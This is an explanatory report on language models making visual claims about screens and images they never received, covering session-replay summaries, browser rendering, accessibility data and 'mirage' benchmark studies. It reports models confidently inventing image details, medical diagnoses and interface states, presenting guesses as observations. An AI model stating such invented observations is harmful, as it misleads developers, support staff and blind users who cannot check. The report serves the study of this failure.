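# Language models' claims about interfaces they were never shown

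## What is an ungrounded visual claim about an interface?

A language model makes an ungrounded visual claim about an interface when it says how a screen looks and nothing in its input establishes that. For example, an online shop might log what each visitor does. The log of one visit shows that a shopper clicked "Pay" four times, that no network request followed, and that the shopper then left. A developer gives the log to a language model and asks what went wrong. The model reports that the Pay button was greyed out and that an error was highlighted in red, but it received only the log, which contains no colours.

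Both parts of that answer are visual claims, which are statements about how a screen looks or looked, including the colour, position, visibility or apparent state of its parts. "The shopper clicked four times" is not a visual claim because it describes an action. The log is text-only input, meaning it includes no image of the screen. Source code, chat transcripts and structured descriptions of a page are also text-only input. Such text can answer some questions about a screen, but this log doesn't show what colour the button was.

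Giving a model such a log is ordinary practice. Many companies use "session replay" software, which records visits to a website so that staff can play them back, and several vendors now add summaries written by a language model. PostHog's documentation of April 2026 describes a summary that uses the stream of clicks, page views and errors but not the video. One of its sample prompts asks about users who dropped off during checkout. Sentry's *Replay Details* describes a similar feature, with chapters that summarise network requests, console logs and other recorded events. The industry was reading moods into click data well before these summaries appeared. *Machine Learning to Predict Digital Frustration from Clickstream Data* (2025) lists commercial tools that look for "rage clicks" and "dead clicks", and Providence's *Design Decisions and Challenges*, by the developers of a small replay tool,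 sets the threshold for a rage click at five clicks within a second, one more than our shopper made.

### True, and still ungrounded

Suppose the developer plays the recording back and finds that the button was grey after all. The claim was true but ungrounded, because the model had no evidence for it.

*Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (2021) tests this by putting "According to" and the name of the source in front of the claim and asking whether an ordinary reader would agree. "According to the log, the shopper clicked Pay four times" passes, but "According to the log, the button was grey" fails even if the button was grey. The test allows inference. In the paper's example, a passage gives George Harrison's date of birth and the release date of his first solo album, and the claim that he was 25 at the release passes because a reader can work out his age from the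 dates. A visual claim may likewise be inferred from text, provided that the conclusion follows from the text.

Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026), in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, state the distinction formally. They write R ⊨ c when a reference text R gives sufficient evidence for a claim c, and R ⊨ ¬c when R contradicts it. Two criteria for calling an answer a hallucination then come apart:

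- Under reference faithfulness, an answer fails if it contains any claim c for which R ⊭ c, that is, any claim that R does not support.
- Under factual correctness, an answer fails only if it contains a claim that R contradicts, or a specific claim that is false.

The checkout log neither supports nor contradicts the claim that the button was grey. The answer is therefore unfaithful to the log whatever colour the button was, but it is incorrect only if the button was not grey. In this report, "ungrounded" means unfaithful, whether or not the claim is correct.

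A model's claim about a shopper's visit can be ungrounded even when it happens to be right. This standard would be too harsh for general-knowledge questions, where, as Valjakka and colleagues argue, a correct answer with a true extra detail should not count as a hallucination merely because a short answer key omits the detail. But they exempt tasks such as summarisation, where the point is to stay within the evidence, and an account of one shopper's visit is a task of that sort. The developer wants to know what happened in this session, and cannot tell from the account whether a guess is correct.

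The word "hallucination" does not reliably identify ungrounded claims. *HalluLens* (2025) uses it for content that departs from a model's input or training data, even if that content is factual. Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, count only false claims. They distinguish the reference world, which determines what is true, from the "view", the part of that world that the model receives. In one of their examples, an agent has the code for a payment form with a "Confirm Payment" button and a "Cancel" button, and says it will click "Submit". No such button exists, so the agent hallucinates. If the agent had said that the Confirm button was blue, whether it hallucinated would depend on the choice of reference world. If that world is only the code, the colour is unknown, and unknown claims do not count. If it is the actual screen, a correct guess does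 not count either. The definition therefore excludes claims that are true but unsupported, which is why a separate term is useful.

### From markup to pixels

Three kinds of text go into a web page. Markup, written in HTML, lists the page's parts, such as a heading, a card-number field and a button. Style rules, written in CSS, set colours, sizes and positions. Scripts, written in JavaScript, are programs that can change the page while someone is using it. Kosaka's *Inside look at modern web browser (part 3)* explains how Chrome turns these into a picture.

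The browser first reads the markup and builds the DOM, or document object model, a live tree of the page's elements and their attributes. It then works out which style rules apply to each element. Layout then gives every visible element a size and a position. Painting sets the order in which elements are drawn, so that a pop-up window appears on top of the page. Finally, the browser converts all this into pixels. The rendered state is what the device displays at a given moment.

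Each step adds information that the earlier steps lack. Kosaka compares the problem to describing a painting over the phone. A friend who hears "a big red circle and a small blue square" doesn't know where the shapes go or how large they are. The DOM can also differ from what appears on the screen. An element with the style "display: none" is in the DOM but not on the screen, and a style rule can insert words that appear on the screen but are not in the DOM. Sizes also depend on the device. Grigorik (2014), in *Render-tree Construction, Layout, and Paint*, gives the example of a box set to half the width of its parent, which is itself half the width of the window. The inner box takes up a quarter of the window's width, so its width in pixels depends on the window.

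The browser also uses the DOM to build the accessibility tree, a simplified tree meant for screen readers (programs that read a page aloud) and also used by many AI agents. According to MDN's *Accessibility tree*, each entry has a name, a description, a role and a state. An entry for the shop might have the name "Pay", the role "button" and the state "disabled". These properties don't include colour, and it can't be inferred from them. According to web.dev's *The Accessibility Tree*, developers can style a standard button as they like without changing its role or behaviour.

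A screenshot is an image of the rendered interface. It shows colour and position directly, but only at one moment and only for the part of the page inside the frame.

### What the model received

Some models accept only text. DeepSeek (2026) lists text as the only modality of its V4 models. Composer 2.5, a coding model in the Cursor code editor, is also text-only. In the forum thread *Composer 2.5 forcing me to use a higher paying model* (2026), a member of Cursor's staff explains that the model rejects any request whose conversation contains an image. The user who started the thread found the error message annoying, but it means that users don't get an invented description of the image.

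A vision-language model accepts both images and text, but an image sent to it may not arrive. According to GitHub's documentation for building on its Copilot assistant, the software automatically shrinks oversized images and skips any it cannot bring within the limits. The model can then receive a question about an image without the image itself. Something similar seems to have happened in *Custom API models cannot read local image file paths; pasted images work*, another report on Cursor's forum. A user gave the file path of a drawing of a yellow rubber duck and got a completely wrong description. When the user pasted the same image into the chat, the model described it correctly, so probably only the file path had reached the model the first time.

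Partial input is harder to notice, because the model does have some information about the interface. It may have the words that text-recognition software found in an image, without their colours or positions, or it may have a caption or a screenshot from before the click that matters. Pendo's *Summarize replays with AI (beta)* says that Pendo removes visible text and certain element attributes from a recording before the summary is generated, so the model doesn't receive the wording of an error message.

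The clearest case of partial input is a Cursor thread from 2026, *Kimi K3 completely broken multimodal capabilities*. One user attached a screenshot of a profile page on Gitee, a site for sharing code, and asked the model Kimi K3 to report only what was visible. The model described a Windows command window running a network test. Asked again, it described a competition leaderboard with scores and usernames. Kimi K3 can read images, and it described the same screenshot correctly on its maker's own website, but Cursor was running a text-only version. Staff explained that each attached image was shrunk to roughly 1,024 pixels on the longer side, and a separate helper model then wrote a description of it. They said Kimi received this description and the file name, "not the pixels". Some users doubted that the helper was working at all. Staff insisted that it was, and agreed that the model should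 not present guesses as observations.

A caption loses detail even when a good model writes it. *Solaris* (2026) reports a test in which leading models, including Claude Fable 5, rebuilt websites as code from a single screenshot. Every model lost information, most of all with photographs. Some of that loss must come from the models rather than the limits of language, because the original pages were themselves built from code. The source of the loss makes little difference to someone relying on the description.

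### Three different errors

The sentence "The Pay button is grey" can go wrong in three ways, depending on what the model had in front of it.

The model may misread an image it was given, for example by reporting a grey button when the screenshot shows a blue one. *Can Humans Dream of Electric Sheep?* (Mickus, Savelli and colleagues, 2026) sorts such mistakes into inventions, mischaracterisations, misread text and miscounts, with a fifth label for the rest. Using any of these labels requires an image to check the answer against.

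The model may instead describe an image that is absent. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) define a mirage as a confident description of an image that nobody supplied. They found that the leading models of 2025 produced one more than 60% of the time on average. They distinguish mirages from ordinary hallucination, in which a model adds false details to a valid situation, such as an invented citation in a real essay. In a mirage, the model proceeds as though the user had sent a picture, and the rest of the conversation builds on that false premise.

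The checkout example belongs to neither type. Nobody mentioned a picture, and the model had evidence about the visit. It inferred how the interface looked from text but didn't say it was inferring. The inference may be sensible, since shops do disable their Pay buttons. "The button may have been disabled, which would explain the repeated clicks" would have been a fair answer to the developer's question. Mickus and colleagues told their annotators not to mark expressions of uncertainty such as "it looks like" as hallucinations, and Liu and colleagues also insist on distinguishing "X is true" from "X is likely true".

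The boundaries are not always sharp. To the person who attached the Gitee screenshot, Kimi K3 seemed to have misread an image, but the model had received only a poor text caption and had drawn an inference from it without saying so. The wording of an answer seldom shows which error occurred, so one has to check what the model received. Asadi and colleagues report that a mirage, taken on its own, is indistinguishable from a description of a real image. The difference matters for repair because a sharper screenshot may help a model that misreads small text but won't help one that never receives the screenshot.

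### Who relies on these claims

Developers are the most obvious group, and a wrong claim mostly wastes their time. In the checkout case, a developer who believes the summary will look for whatever disabled the button. But a normal-looking button that had lost its connection to the payment script could have left the same log. PostHog's *How we built user behavior analysis with multi-modal LLMs*, written at the end of 2025, describes a similar mistake. Websites often log errors that no visitor notices. Models that read those errors produced summaries in which the user had failed at everything, when the user had got what they came for. Filtering out the errors first did not solve the problem. The engineers then began cutting a clip of about ten seconds around each error that had supposedly blocked the user and having a second model check what had been on the screen.

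Developers also ask coding agents, models that write and run software through tools, to judge the look of their own work. Willison (2026) told one to check from screenshots that two new pages looked OK, and it replied that both looked good. The agent had the screenshots, but the Claude iPhone app did not yet display images that the agent opened, so anyone following along on a phone could not check its answer against them.

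An ungrounded claim can lead designers and user researchers to fix a problem that nobody had. Rosenfeld Media's *Human vs. machine* reports that the Nielsen Norman Group, a usability consultancy, tested AI tools for analysing user research and found that they "hallucinate findings". Providence's developers saw this in their own product, which ran on the older GPT-4o models. An early summary included praise for an application's "consistent successful API requests", although the session contained no such requests. A false report of a red error message could similarly lead a designer to rewrite a message that never appeared.

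Support staff read these summaries while a customer is waiting. *Replay Vision*, PostHog's newer product, can post a session summary to a team's chat with the support ticket. It gives the model a video of the session as well as the events, so its visual claims have some basis. When a summary is based only on events, an employee may tell a customer to correct a field marked in red that doesn't exist.

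Blind users are in the weakest position to catch an error. A screen reader announces an element's role, name, state and value, which is enough to operate a well-built page but gives little information about how the page looks. To learn that, blind users have to ask another person or, increasingly, a model. The developer in the checkout example can check the button's colour in the recording, but a blind shopper who is told that the Pay button is greyed out cannot check by looking, and may give up on a purchase that would have gone through.

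## What can text establish about how a screen looks?

Whether a model could know that a Pay button was greyed out depends on the text it received. A click log records almost nothing about how the screen looked, while the browser's measurements can identify a colour more exactly than a screenshot does.

### From a user's account to a screenshot

A user's account is the weakest textual evidence of how a screen looks. If a customer writes "the button was grey and nothing happened", a model can repeat that as the customer's report. But the customer may have misremembered, or may have inferred that the button was grey because nothing happened.

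An event log is more reliable but narrower. In the source code for the replay recorder made by Datadog, a monitoring software company, each mouse record holds an element identifier, the type of action and a pair of coordinates. According to Datadog's documentation, the recorder also saves the page's DOM and CSS, and the replay is a reconstruction of the page rather than a video. The button's colour may therefore be recoverable from the full recording, even though a model that receives only the events can't know it.

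Source code contains the rules for producing many possible screens. The DOM is closer to a particular screen because it reflects what the scripts have done so far. It shows whether a Pay button has the "disabled" attribute, but usually not what colour the button is, because most colours come from style rules stored elsewhere.

The accessibility tree gives a control's state more directly but includes almost nothing about its appearance. *TimeWarp* (2026), a test of web agents on old versions of websites, prints one wiki page as HTML, as an accessibility tree and as a screenshot. In the tree, the page's title is one line with the role "heading", the text "HomePage" and the word "visible", but no size, typeface or colour. The tree's nesting can also differ from the visual layout, and *A11y-Compressor* (2026) argues that, because of this, methods for shortening the tree often lose spatial relationships.

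Even the words in the accessibility tree may differ from the words on the screen. W3C's *Accessible Rich Internet Applications (WAI-ARIA) 1.3* describes a link that appears as "Go to checkout" on the screen but is "Check out now" to a screen reader. It warns that a sighted support technician could tell a blind customer to click a link that the customer cannot find. A model that reads only the tree would make the reverse mistake and tell a sighted user to click "Check out now."

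Once the browser has applied every style rule, a program can read the resulting values, called computed styles, along with each element's position. It can then calculate whether two elements overlap. If the Pay button runs from 600 to 648 pixels below the top of the window, and a cookie banner as wide as the window runs from 620 to 700, they overlap by 28 rows of pixels. To tell which is on top, the program also needs the stacking order.

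Design files also list shapes, colours and coordinates, so the same arithmetic works on them. However, GPT-4 has reported nonexistent overlaps when reviewing interfaces from such data. A design file describes the intended screen, which may differ from the one the developers built, and only a screenshot shows the built screen directly.

| Input | Disabled control | Highlight | Overlap | Contrast | Visibility |
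|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| User's account | That the user thought so | What the user remembers | What the user noticed | No ratio | What the user noticed |
| Event log | Clicks count against a native "disabled" attribute | Nothing about colour | Sometimes, which element received the click | Nothing | Nothing certain |
| Source code | The rules that disable it | The rules that colour it | Possible overlaps | Declared colours, if no rule is missing | The rules that hide it |
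| DOM | The current attribute | An "invalid" state, but rarely a colour | Little | Only colours set on the element itself | Whether the element exists |
| Accessibility tree | The reported state | An "invalid" state, but no colour | Little or nothing | Nothing | What assistive technology can reach |
| Computed styles and positions | The exact styling | The exact colour and border | Calculable, given the stacking order | Calculable on a plain background | Mostly calculable |
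| Design file | The intended look | The intended colour | Calculable for the design | Calculable for the design | The intended layout |
| Screenshot | Whether it looks disabled | Shown | Shown, unless the upper element is transparent | Approximate | Shown, within the frame |

### Disabled, or only grey

A developer can write a Pay button that seems to be disabled in at least three ways:

```html
<button disabled>Pay</button>
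<button aria-disabled="true">Pay</button>
<button class="muted">Pay</button>
```

Users cannot click a button that has HTML's "disabled" attribute or move the keyboard focus to it. HTML Accessibility's *re-upped* (2021), a short note on the attribute, explains that such a control will "usually" be dimmed or greyed out. A site's style rules can replace this default look. WPT's *Pointer Events properties tests*, one of the shared tests that browser makers run, contains a disabled button with a purple background and an orange border, so a model that inferred from the attribute that this button was grey would be wrong.

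The second button uses ARIA, a set of attributes that describe controls to screen readers and other assistive technology. Here "aria-disabled" changes only that description. CodeShack's *The HTML aria-disabled attribute* explains that the button still takes focus, responds to clicks and submits its form unless a script stops it. W3C advises developers to grey out such a control themselves, so the button may look normal if they forgot. ARIA roles don't make the browser supply any styling either, according to W3C's *WAI-ARIA Authoring Practices 1.2* (2021).

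The third button has the class name "muted". A style rule may use that name to make the button pale, so that it looks disabled to a sighted shopper even though the accessibility tree lists it as an ordinary working button. Without the style rule, the class name is only a hint about how the button looks.

A transparent element on top of a button can also block clicks, even when the button looks normal and is enabled. *Understanding Tool-Mediated Interaction Failures in Agentic GUI Software* (Shao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a case from UI-TARS-desktop, an agent that operates a computer by looking at its screen. When asked to send a WhatsApp message, the agent typed the text and clicked the send button. But it had left its own small transparent status window on top of the button. The window took the click, so the message was never sent, and the screenshot would not have revealed the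 problem.

Playwright, a browser automation tool used to test websites, checks separately whether an element is visible, whether it is enabled and whether it would receive a click. It counts a completely transparent element as visible, so the word "visible" in a test report isn't enough for a model to establish whether anyone could see a button.

Cypress' *Interacting with Elements*, documentation for a similar tool, gives code for detecting whether an element, such as a button, is covered. The code finds the centre of the button's box and looks up the topmost element there. If that element is neither the button nor something inside it, something is probably covering the button. The check tests only the centre, so it would miss a banner across the lower third. It also cannot show whether the covering was intended. Playwright's documentation warns that some sites deliberately place an element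 over a button to intercept the click, and that this looks the same as a bug.

### What the checkout log supports

The checkout log contains four clicks on Pay and no network request. The model's explanation was that the button was greyed out. If "greyed out" means disabled with the HTML `disabled` attribute, the four clicks are evidence against that explanation.

WHATWG's *Form control infrastructure*, part of the HTML standard, requires a disabled control to block click events triggered by a user's actions. *Expand disabled form control event handling spec text* (hjanuschka, 2026), a proposal to update the standard, reports that Chrome, Safari and Firefox also block the events for pressing a mouse button, releasing it and double-clicking. If a user presses an icon inside a disabled button, the icon receives the event, but the button and everything that contains it do not. A recorder listening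 on the whole page would therefore miss the event.

"Pointer events" are an exception. These are a newer family of signals that cover mice, pens and touch, and browsers still send them to disabled controls. It therefore matters what the recorder counts as a click:

- Embrace's *User Interactions* describes a recorder that listens only for click events and skips any element with the "disabled" attribute. Four clicks in its log mean that the button did not have the attribute at those moments.
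- Datadog's recorder listens for click events too, but it also saves the pointer event for the end of a press, under the name "MouseUp". A press on a disabled button could therefore leave a MouseUp record with no click beside it. If some later program rewrote that record as "clicked Pay", the log would be misleading.

If the log contains real click events, the button was almost certainly not natively disabled. It is also less likely that the shop used the familiar design of disabling Pay after the first click to prevent a double charge, because the other three clicks would then be missing from the log. An invisible overlay is less likely too. Datadog's recorder, for example, stores the identifier of the element that received the event, which would have been the overlay's.

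None of this rules out a grey button. Several explanations remain:

- The script that should have sent the payment crashed or never loaded, and the button looked normal.
- The button had "aria-disabled", and a script ignored the clicks. It was grey if the developers followed W3C's advice.
- A style rule made the button pale until the form was complete, and a script ignored clicks until then.
- The browser found a missing or invalid entry and refused to submit the form. An error message may have appeared, perhaps in a part of the page that the shopper couldn't see.
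- The payment request did go out, but the recorder failed to capture it.

The button would probably be grey under the second and third explanations, but the log does not support them any more than the others. Sentry (2023) defines a "dead click" as a click on an interactive element that causes no change to the DOM within a few seconds, and lists a broken button and a disabled-looking one as possible causes. Still, if the recorder marked the four clicks as dead, the shop probably didn't insert a new error message, because that would have changed the DOM. The browser could have shown its own warning bubble, which isn't part of the DOM.

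A model could fairly report that the clicks registered, that no request followed, and that a failed script or an incomplete form might explain the missing request. The developer could then check the recording for script errors and for the button's attributes at the first click. Datadog's recorder is based on rrweb, an open-source recorder that saves every change to the DOM, so the recording would show when a script added or removed "disabled".

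### Calculating contrast

Contrast is one visual property a model can calculate from text. The Web Content Accessibility Guidelines (WCAG), W3C's standard for accessible pages, define it as a ratio between the brightness of the text and its background. *Contrast (Minimum)* requires at least 4.5 to 1 for ordinary text and 3 to 1 for large text.

The formula starts from each colour's red, green and blue values, which run from 0 to 255. W3C's *MathML version of the relative luminance definition* converts each value to a fraction s of the maximum. If s is at most 0.04045, the adjusted value is s / 12.92. Otherwise it is ((s + 0.055) / 1.055)^2.4. Call the three adjusted values R, G and B. The relative luminance L is their weighted sum:

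L = 0.2126 R + 0.7152 G + 0.0722 B

Green has the largest weight in the formula for relative luminance because the eye is most sensitive to it. The contrast ratio between two colours is (L₁ + 0.05) / (L₂ + 0.05), where L₁ is the relative luminance of the lighter colour and L₂ is that of the darker one.

Take text with the colour #777777 on a white background:

1. The hexadecimal number 77 is 119, so each channel is 119 / 255 ≈ 0.4667.
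2. The adjusted value is ((0.4667 + 0.055) / 1.055)^2.4 ≈ 0.1845.
3. All three channels are equal and the weights add up to 1, so L is also 0.1845. For white, L is 1.
4. The ratio is 1.05 / 0.2345 ≈ 4.48.

The text narrowly fails. A tool that rounds the contrast ratio to one decimal place would display 4.5:1 and might pass the text, but W3C's *Understanding SC 1.4.3 Contrast (Minimum) (Level AA)* forbids rounding and notes that 4.499:1 does not meet the 4.5:1 minimum.

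Now suppose that the model received only the code for the text and its white background. A parent element outside the excerpt has the style "opacity: 0.5", which makes everything inside it half transparent. On a white page, each channel of the text becomes an equal mixture of 119 and 255:

1. 0.5 × 119 + 0.5 × 255 = 187, which gives the colour #BBBBBB.
2. 187 / 255 ≈ 0.7333, and the adjusted value is about 0.4969.
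3. The ratio is 1.05 / 0.5469 ≈ 1.92.

The text is now very faint. The model's contrast ratio of 4.48 was correct for the colours in the excerpt, but not for the screen. Calculating the ratio on screen requires knowing both the parent's opacity and what lies behind it. If the white background is inside the half-transparent parent and the page behind the parent is black, the text and its background both darken, and the ratio is about 2.8.

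The pale label's contrast ratio of 1.92 breaks W3C's rule only if the button is active, which the colours don't show. W3C exempts text in inactive controls, so the label fails if the button only looks disabled.

Text is a better input than a screenshot for checking colour contrast, provided it includes all the relevant information. The U.S. Access Board's *Contrast*, a guide for testing government websites, cites W3C's suggestion to take the colours from the browser or from the markup and stylesheets instead of the text as it appears on the screen. Screens smooth the edges of letters with intermediate shades, so a colour sampled from a screenshot may not be the one the developer chose.

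### Why complete source code is still not enough

A longer excerpt might supply a missing parent element. But even the shop's complete source code would not establish what a particular shopper saw, because that also depends on conditions outside the code.

The same page can look different depending on screen width. For example, a style rule may move the Pay button below a long order summary only in windows narrower than 600 pixels. A shopper on a phone then has to scroll to find the button, which a shopper on a laptop sees at once. Scrolling also changes what is visible, since a header fixed to the top of the window covers whatever passes beneath it.

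Fonts can change the layout too. If the shop's chosen font fails to load, the browser substitutes another, whose letters may be wider. A label that fitted on one line may then take two and push the rest of the form down. Many sites also have a dark theme with different colours, and contrast has to be recalculated for those.

In the checkout case, the state of the scripts matters most. The code might disable the Pay button until the card number has sixteen digits. A model can then infer that the button would still be disabled after fifteen digits, but not how many digits this shopper had typed. To describe the screen, it may also need to know what the server sent, or which version of the page the shop was testing that day.

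Source code supports conditional claims about how a screen looks. A model can infer from the code that a button moves below the summary in narrow windows. To say where the button was for a particular shopper, it also needs the width of that shopper's window. Chrome for Developers' *Streamline your AI coding workflow with Chrome DevTools for agents 1.0* (2026), which announces browser tools for coding agents, acknowledges that AI tools can write a complex application without being able to inspect it in a live browser. The new tools let an agent resize the window and imitate different devices, but the agent still has to choose which conditions to test.

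### What a screenshot leaves out

A screenshot answers many questions that code leaves open, but some facts about an interface are easier to find in text. A reader of the stylesheet can distinguish #777777 from #767676, which few people could do by eye. The second is one step darker and passes the WCAG contrast test on a white background, at about 4.54 to 1. The DOM can also contain details that a screenshot may not show, such as the items in a closed menu, a form field further down the page and a button's "disabled" attribute.

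Hidden content can mislead a model. A developer may put the message "Card number is invalid" in the page from the start and hide it until someone makes a mistake. W3C permits this as long as the message stays hidden from everyone while the entry is valid. The words are then in the DOM even when a purchase succeeds. The attribute "aria-invalid" is better evidence, since developers should set it to true when an entry fails. It doesn't specify a colour, though, so a model can use it to report an invalid entry but not a red border.

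Text descriptions can also be missing or wrong. *Trained on What Screen Readers Cannot Read* (2026) examined collections of app screens that researchers use to build agents. In the newer collection, about 43% of the elements that needed a description had none. For input controls the figure was 73%, or 69% if hint text counts as a name. *Tactile* (2026), which describes an agent that relies on accessibility data, lists incorrect and out-of-date entries among its limitations. The agent can fall back on software that recognises text in images, but that software fails on low-contrast text, icons without words and overlapping windows, which are common subjects of visual claims.

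Developers differ on whether to give agents screenshots, structural text or both. The benchmark *OS-Omni* (2026) uses only screenshots in its main tests because not every application provides clean structured data. Among the 40 open-source agents that Shao and colleagues studied, 58% relied on screenshots alone, 15% on structural text alone and 27% on both. They also found agents acting on stale or incomplete information from their tools. *Building Browser Agents* (2025) recommends combining the accessibility tree with screenshots because many live websites do not fully meet accessibility guidelines.

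The most informative comparison is in *Read More, Think More* (Enomoto, Obara et al., 2026), which gave agents 330 workplace tasks, such as sorting lists and filling in forms, and varied the description of the page. At high reasoning effort, GPT-5.1 completed 55.8% of the tasks with the accessibility tree alone, 59.7% with the tree and a screenshot, and 73.3% with HTML that included layout styles but no screenshot. Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 52.4%, 53.6% and 67.0% under the same three conditions.

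Richer text therefore helped these models more than a picture did. The HTML included each element's stacking order, and fewer of the agents' clicks landed on an overlapping element. Enomoto and colleagues suggest that the stronger models used the stacking order to work out which element was on top, although they did not test this by removing that information. Their experiment measured completed tasks rather than the accuracy of visual claims, and an agent can complete a task such as sorting a list without knowing what colour the list is.

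The HTML averaged about 57,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process) per step, against about 7,000 for the tree, and the extra text did not help every model. The small open model gpt-oss-20b, also on its high setting, fell from 46.4% with the tree to 27.6% with HTML. With HTML, it tried far more often to use elements that did not exist on the page.

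## How often do models describe images they were not given?

A developer who asks a model about a screenshot may not know that the screenshot never arrived. Asadi and colleagues tested leading 2025 models on the same problem with other kinds of images, and the models confidently described the missing image more than 60% of the time on average. The rate depends heavily on how the questions are worded and how the answers are scored. OpenAI's tests of the same failure have produced rates from 9% to 89%.

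### The Phantom-0 test

Phantom-0, a test set by Asadi and colleagues, has 200 questions, ten in each of 20 categories. Each question asks about a picture, for example "What type of fracture is visible in this chest X-ray?", but no picture comes with it. The categories cover medicine, biology, other sciences, geography, art, technical drawings, everyday scenes and reading text in images. The models received no system prompt (a developer's standing instructions to a model) and no hint that anything was missing. When a question could be mistaken for a general-knowledge question, such as one about the phase of the moon, the researchers added "Answer based on the image."

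A good answer would say that no image had arrived and ask for it. The mirage rate is the share of answers that neither mention the missing image nor express uncertainty. Asadi and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, some of them at more than one reasoning setting. They chart each model's rate without giving exact values, but note that the newest version of a model sometimes had a higher rate than its predecessors.

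With 200 questions, the margin of error for one model is about seven percentage points. A single category has only ten questions, so its rate could easily be off by 30 points.

The invented details were often very specific. Gemini 3 Pro read "BYR 3342" from a Texas number plate and counted 98 people in a crowd. Asked which celestial object the image showed, GPT-4.1 described Saturn's rings, Gemini 3 Pro the polar ice cap on Mars, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 the dark plains of the Moon. GPT-5 wrote a formal radiology report on a chest X-ray and found nothing wrong.

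In a second experiment, Asadi and colleagues asked Gemini 3 Pro to describe and diagnose five kinds of medical image, 200 times each, again without supplying any images. The most common results included "normal" and no diagnosis, but diseases together outnumbered these. The model often diagnosed heart attacks, melanomas and carcinomas. The researchers told it that there was one attachment and asked for a "final diagnosis", which probably encouraged it to find a disease.

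### What changes the rate

Asadi and colleagues repeated the Phantom-0 test with an instruction that developers often use: "Base your statements on the visual evidence in the data." The instruction raised the mirage rate for every model except one that used extended thinking, and most models then gave confident answers 90% to 100% of the time. Such instructions improve accuracy when the image is present.

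Putting the line "Number of attachments: 1" before each question also raised the rates sharply. The line imitates the information that software adds to a request when a user uploads a file.

The models noticed the missing image more often in their makers' chat products than through the API, the interface that developers use to call a model from their own software. Asadi and colleagues suspect that the companies have added safeguards to the chat products, but the attachment line seemed to disable them and raised the rates of describing missing images to a similar level. Alternatively, the chat software may give the model information about which files the user has uploaded, so a false statement about attachments would mislead it in the same way.

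A tool built on the API would recreate one of the worst conditions in the study if it failed to send a screenshot but still wrote "screenshot attached" in the request.

### What the judge counted

Asadi and colleagues' definition of a mirage requires a description of an image, but their scoring did not require one. They gave each answer to GPT-5, without the question, and asked whether the answer mentioned a missing image or showed uncertainty. If it did neither, they counted it as a mirage.

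Some answers could therefore be counted as mirages by mistake. For example, a model asked to examine a photograph of a retina for signs of diabetes might reply with a general list of the signs doctors look for. That answer could count as a mirage because the model doesn't mention the missing image or express doubt, even though it doesn't describe a picture. A refusal to diagnose on safety grounds could count too, as could an empty reply. In the diagnosis experiment, Asadi and colleagues put refusals and empty replies in a separate group with answers in which the model noticed the missing image, but the Phantom-0 scoring has no such group.

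The rule can also miss invented descriptions. "This appears to be a chest X-ray with a possible rib fracture" expresses uncertainty about the fracture, so the judge might pass it, even though the X-ray doesn't exist. Asadi and colleagues do not describe any human check of the judge's decisions, so it is unclear which kind of error was more common. The 20 answers they print are all clearly invented, but they chose those as examples.

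Short answers are harder to classify. If a model names only an art movement, it may have invented a painting or guessed a likely answer from the question. *Mirage Probes* (Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2026) argues that these are two different failures, which the Phantom-0 score combines.

Mirage rates remain high under a stricter judge, at least in smaller models. In *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026) gave ten open models questions with a blank image, a wrong image of the same kind, or an unrelated image. Their judge saw the question, the answer and a caption of the image the model had received, and they checked the judge against 420 human labels. An answer did not count as a mirage if it pointed out the problem or described the image the model was given. Before any extra training, the models produced mirages on 45% to 88% of these inputs.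 A blank image is slightly different from no image, but this result makes it unlikely that the high rates on Phantom-0 come only from careless judging.

Rates from different papers are also hard to compare because the papers define them differently. In *Detect Before You Leap* (2026), "mirage rate" means the share of all requests, good and bad, in which a filter wrongly lets a blank or unrelated image through. Three quarters of the requests in that test are bad, so a system that never declines scores 75%. Under Asadi and colleagues' definition, a system that always answered confidently would score 100%.

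### Right answers without the image

A model can also answer correctly about an image it never received. To measure this, Asadi and colleagues took six standard benchmarks of visual understanding and ran four models on them with and without the images. They define the mirage score as:

mirage score = accuracy without images / accuracy with images × 100%

For example, GPT-5.1 correctly answered 61.5% of the questions in MicroVQA, a benchmark about microscope images, when it had the images. Without them, it correctly answered 456 of 1,042, or 43.8%. Its mirage score is therefore about 71%. Across the models and benchmarks, the average score was 70% to 80%, and scores on individual benchmarks ranged from 60% to 99%.

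The mirage rate counts confident answers to unanswerable questions, while the mirage score counts correct ones. Lucky guesses raise the score, so a high score does not show that a model made little use of the images. VQA-RAD, one of the six benchmarks, consists of yes-or-no questions about medical scans. If a model gets 80% right with the scans and guesses at random without them, its mirage score is 62.5% (50/80). MicroVQA has five options per question, so pure guessing would give GPT-5.1 a score of about 33%. It actually scored 71%, well above that, so the wording of the questions must reveal a good deal about the answers.

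Asadi and colleagues then built a filter called B-Clean, which removes every question that any of the compared models answered correctly without the image. They tested the models again on the remaining questions. The table shows the results for three benchmarks. The accuracies without images and the mirage scores are calculated from the counts in the paper.

| Benchmark | Model | With images | Without images | Mirage score | With images, after B-Clean |
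|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MicroVQA | GPT-5.1 | 61.5% | 43.8% | 71% | 15.4% |
| MicroVQA | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 63.5% | 44.9% | 71% | 22.1% |
| MicroVQA | Gemini 3 Pro | 68.8% | 32.1% | 47% | 23.2% |
| MedXpertQA-MM | GPT-5.1 | 65.5% | 43.9% | 67% | 41.1% |
| MedXpertQA-MM | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 65.9% | 49.2% | 75% | 39.1% |
| MedXpertQA-MM | Gemini 3 Pro | 77.8% | 37.9% | 49% | 52.3% |
| MMMU-Pro | GPT-5.1 | 76.0% | 47.9% | 63% | 67.1% |
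| MMMU-Pro | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 68.0% | 49.6% | 73% | 68.2% |
| MMMU-Pro | Gemini 3 Pro | 81.0% | 44.6% | 55% | 72.8% |

These numbers do not entirely fit the paper's summary, in which Asadi and colleagues write that the models' accuracy without images was in every case greater than the amount the images added. This is false for Gemini 3 Pro on two of these benchmarks. On MicroVQA, for example, it scored 32.1% without images, and the images added 36.7 points. The counts may come from a separate run.

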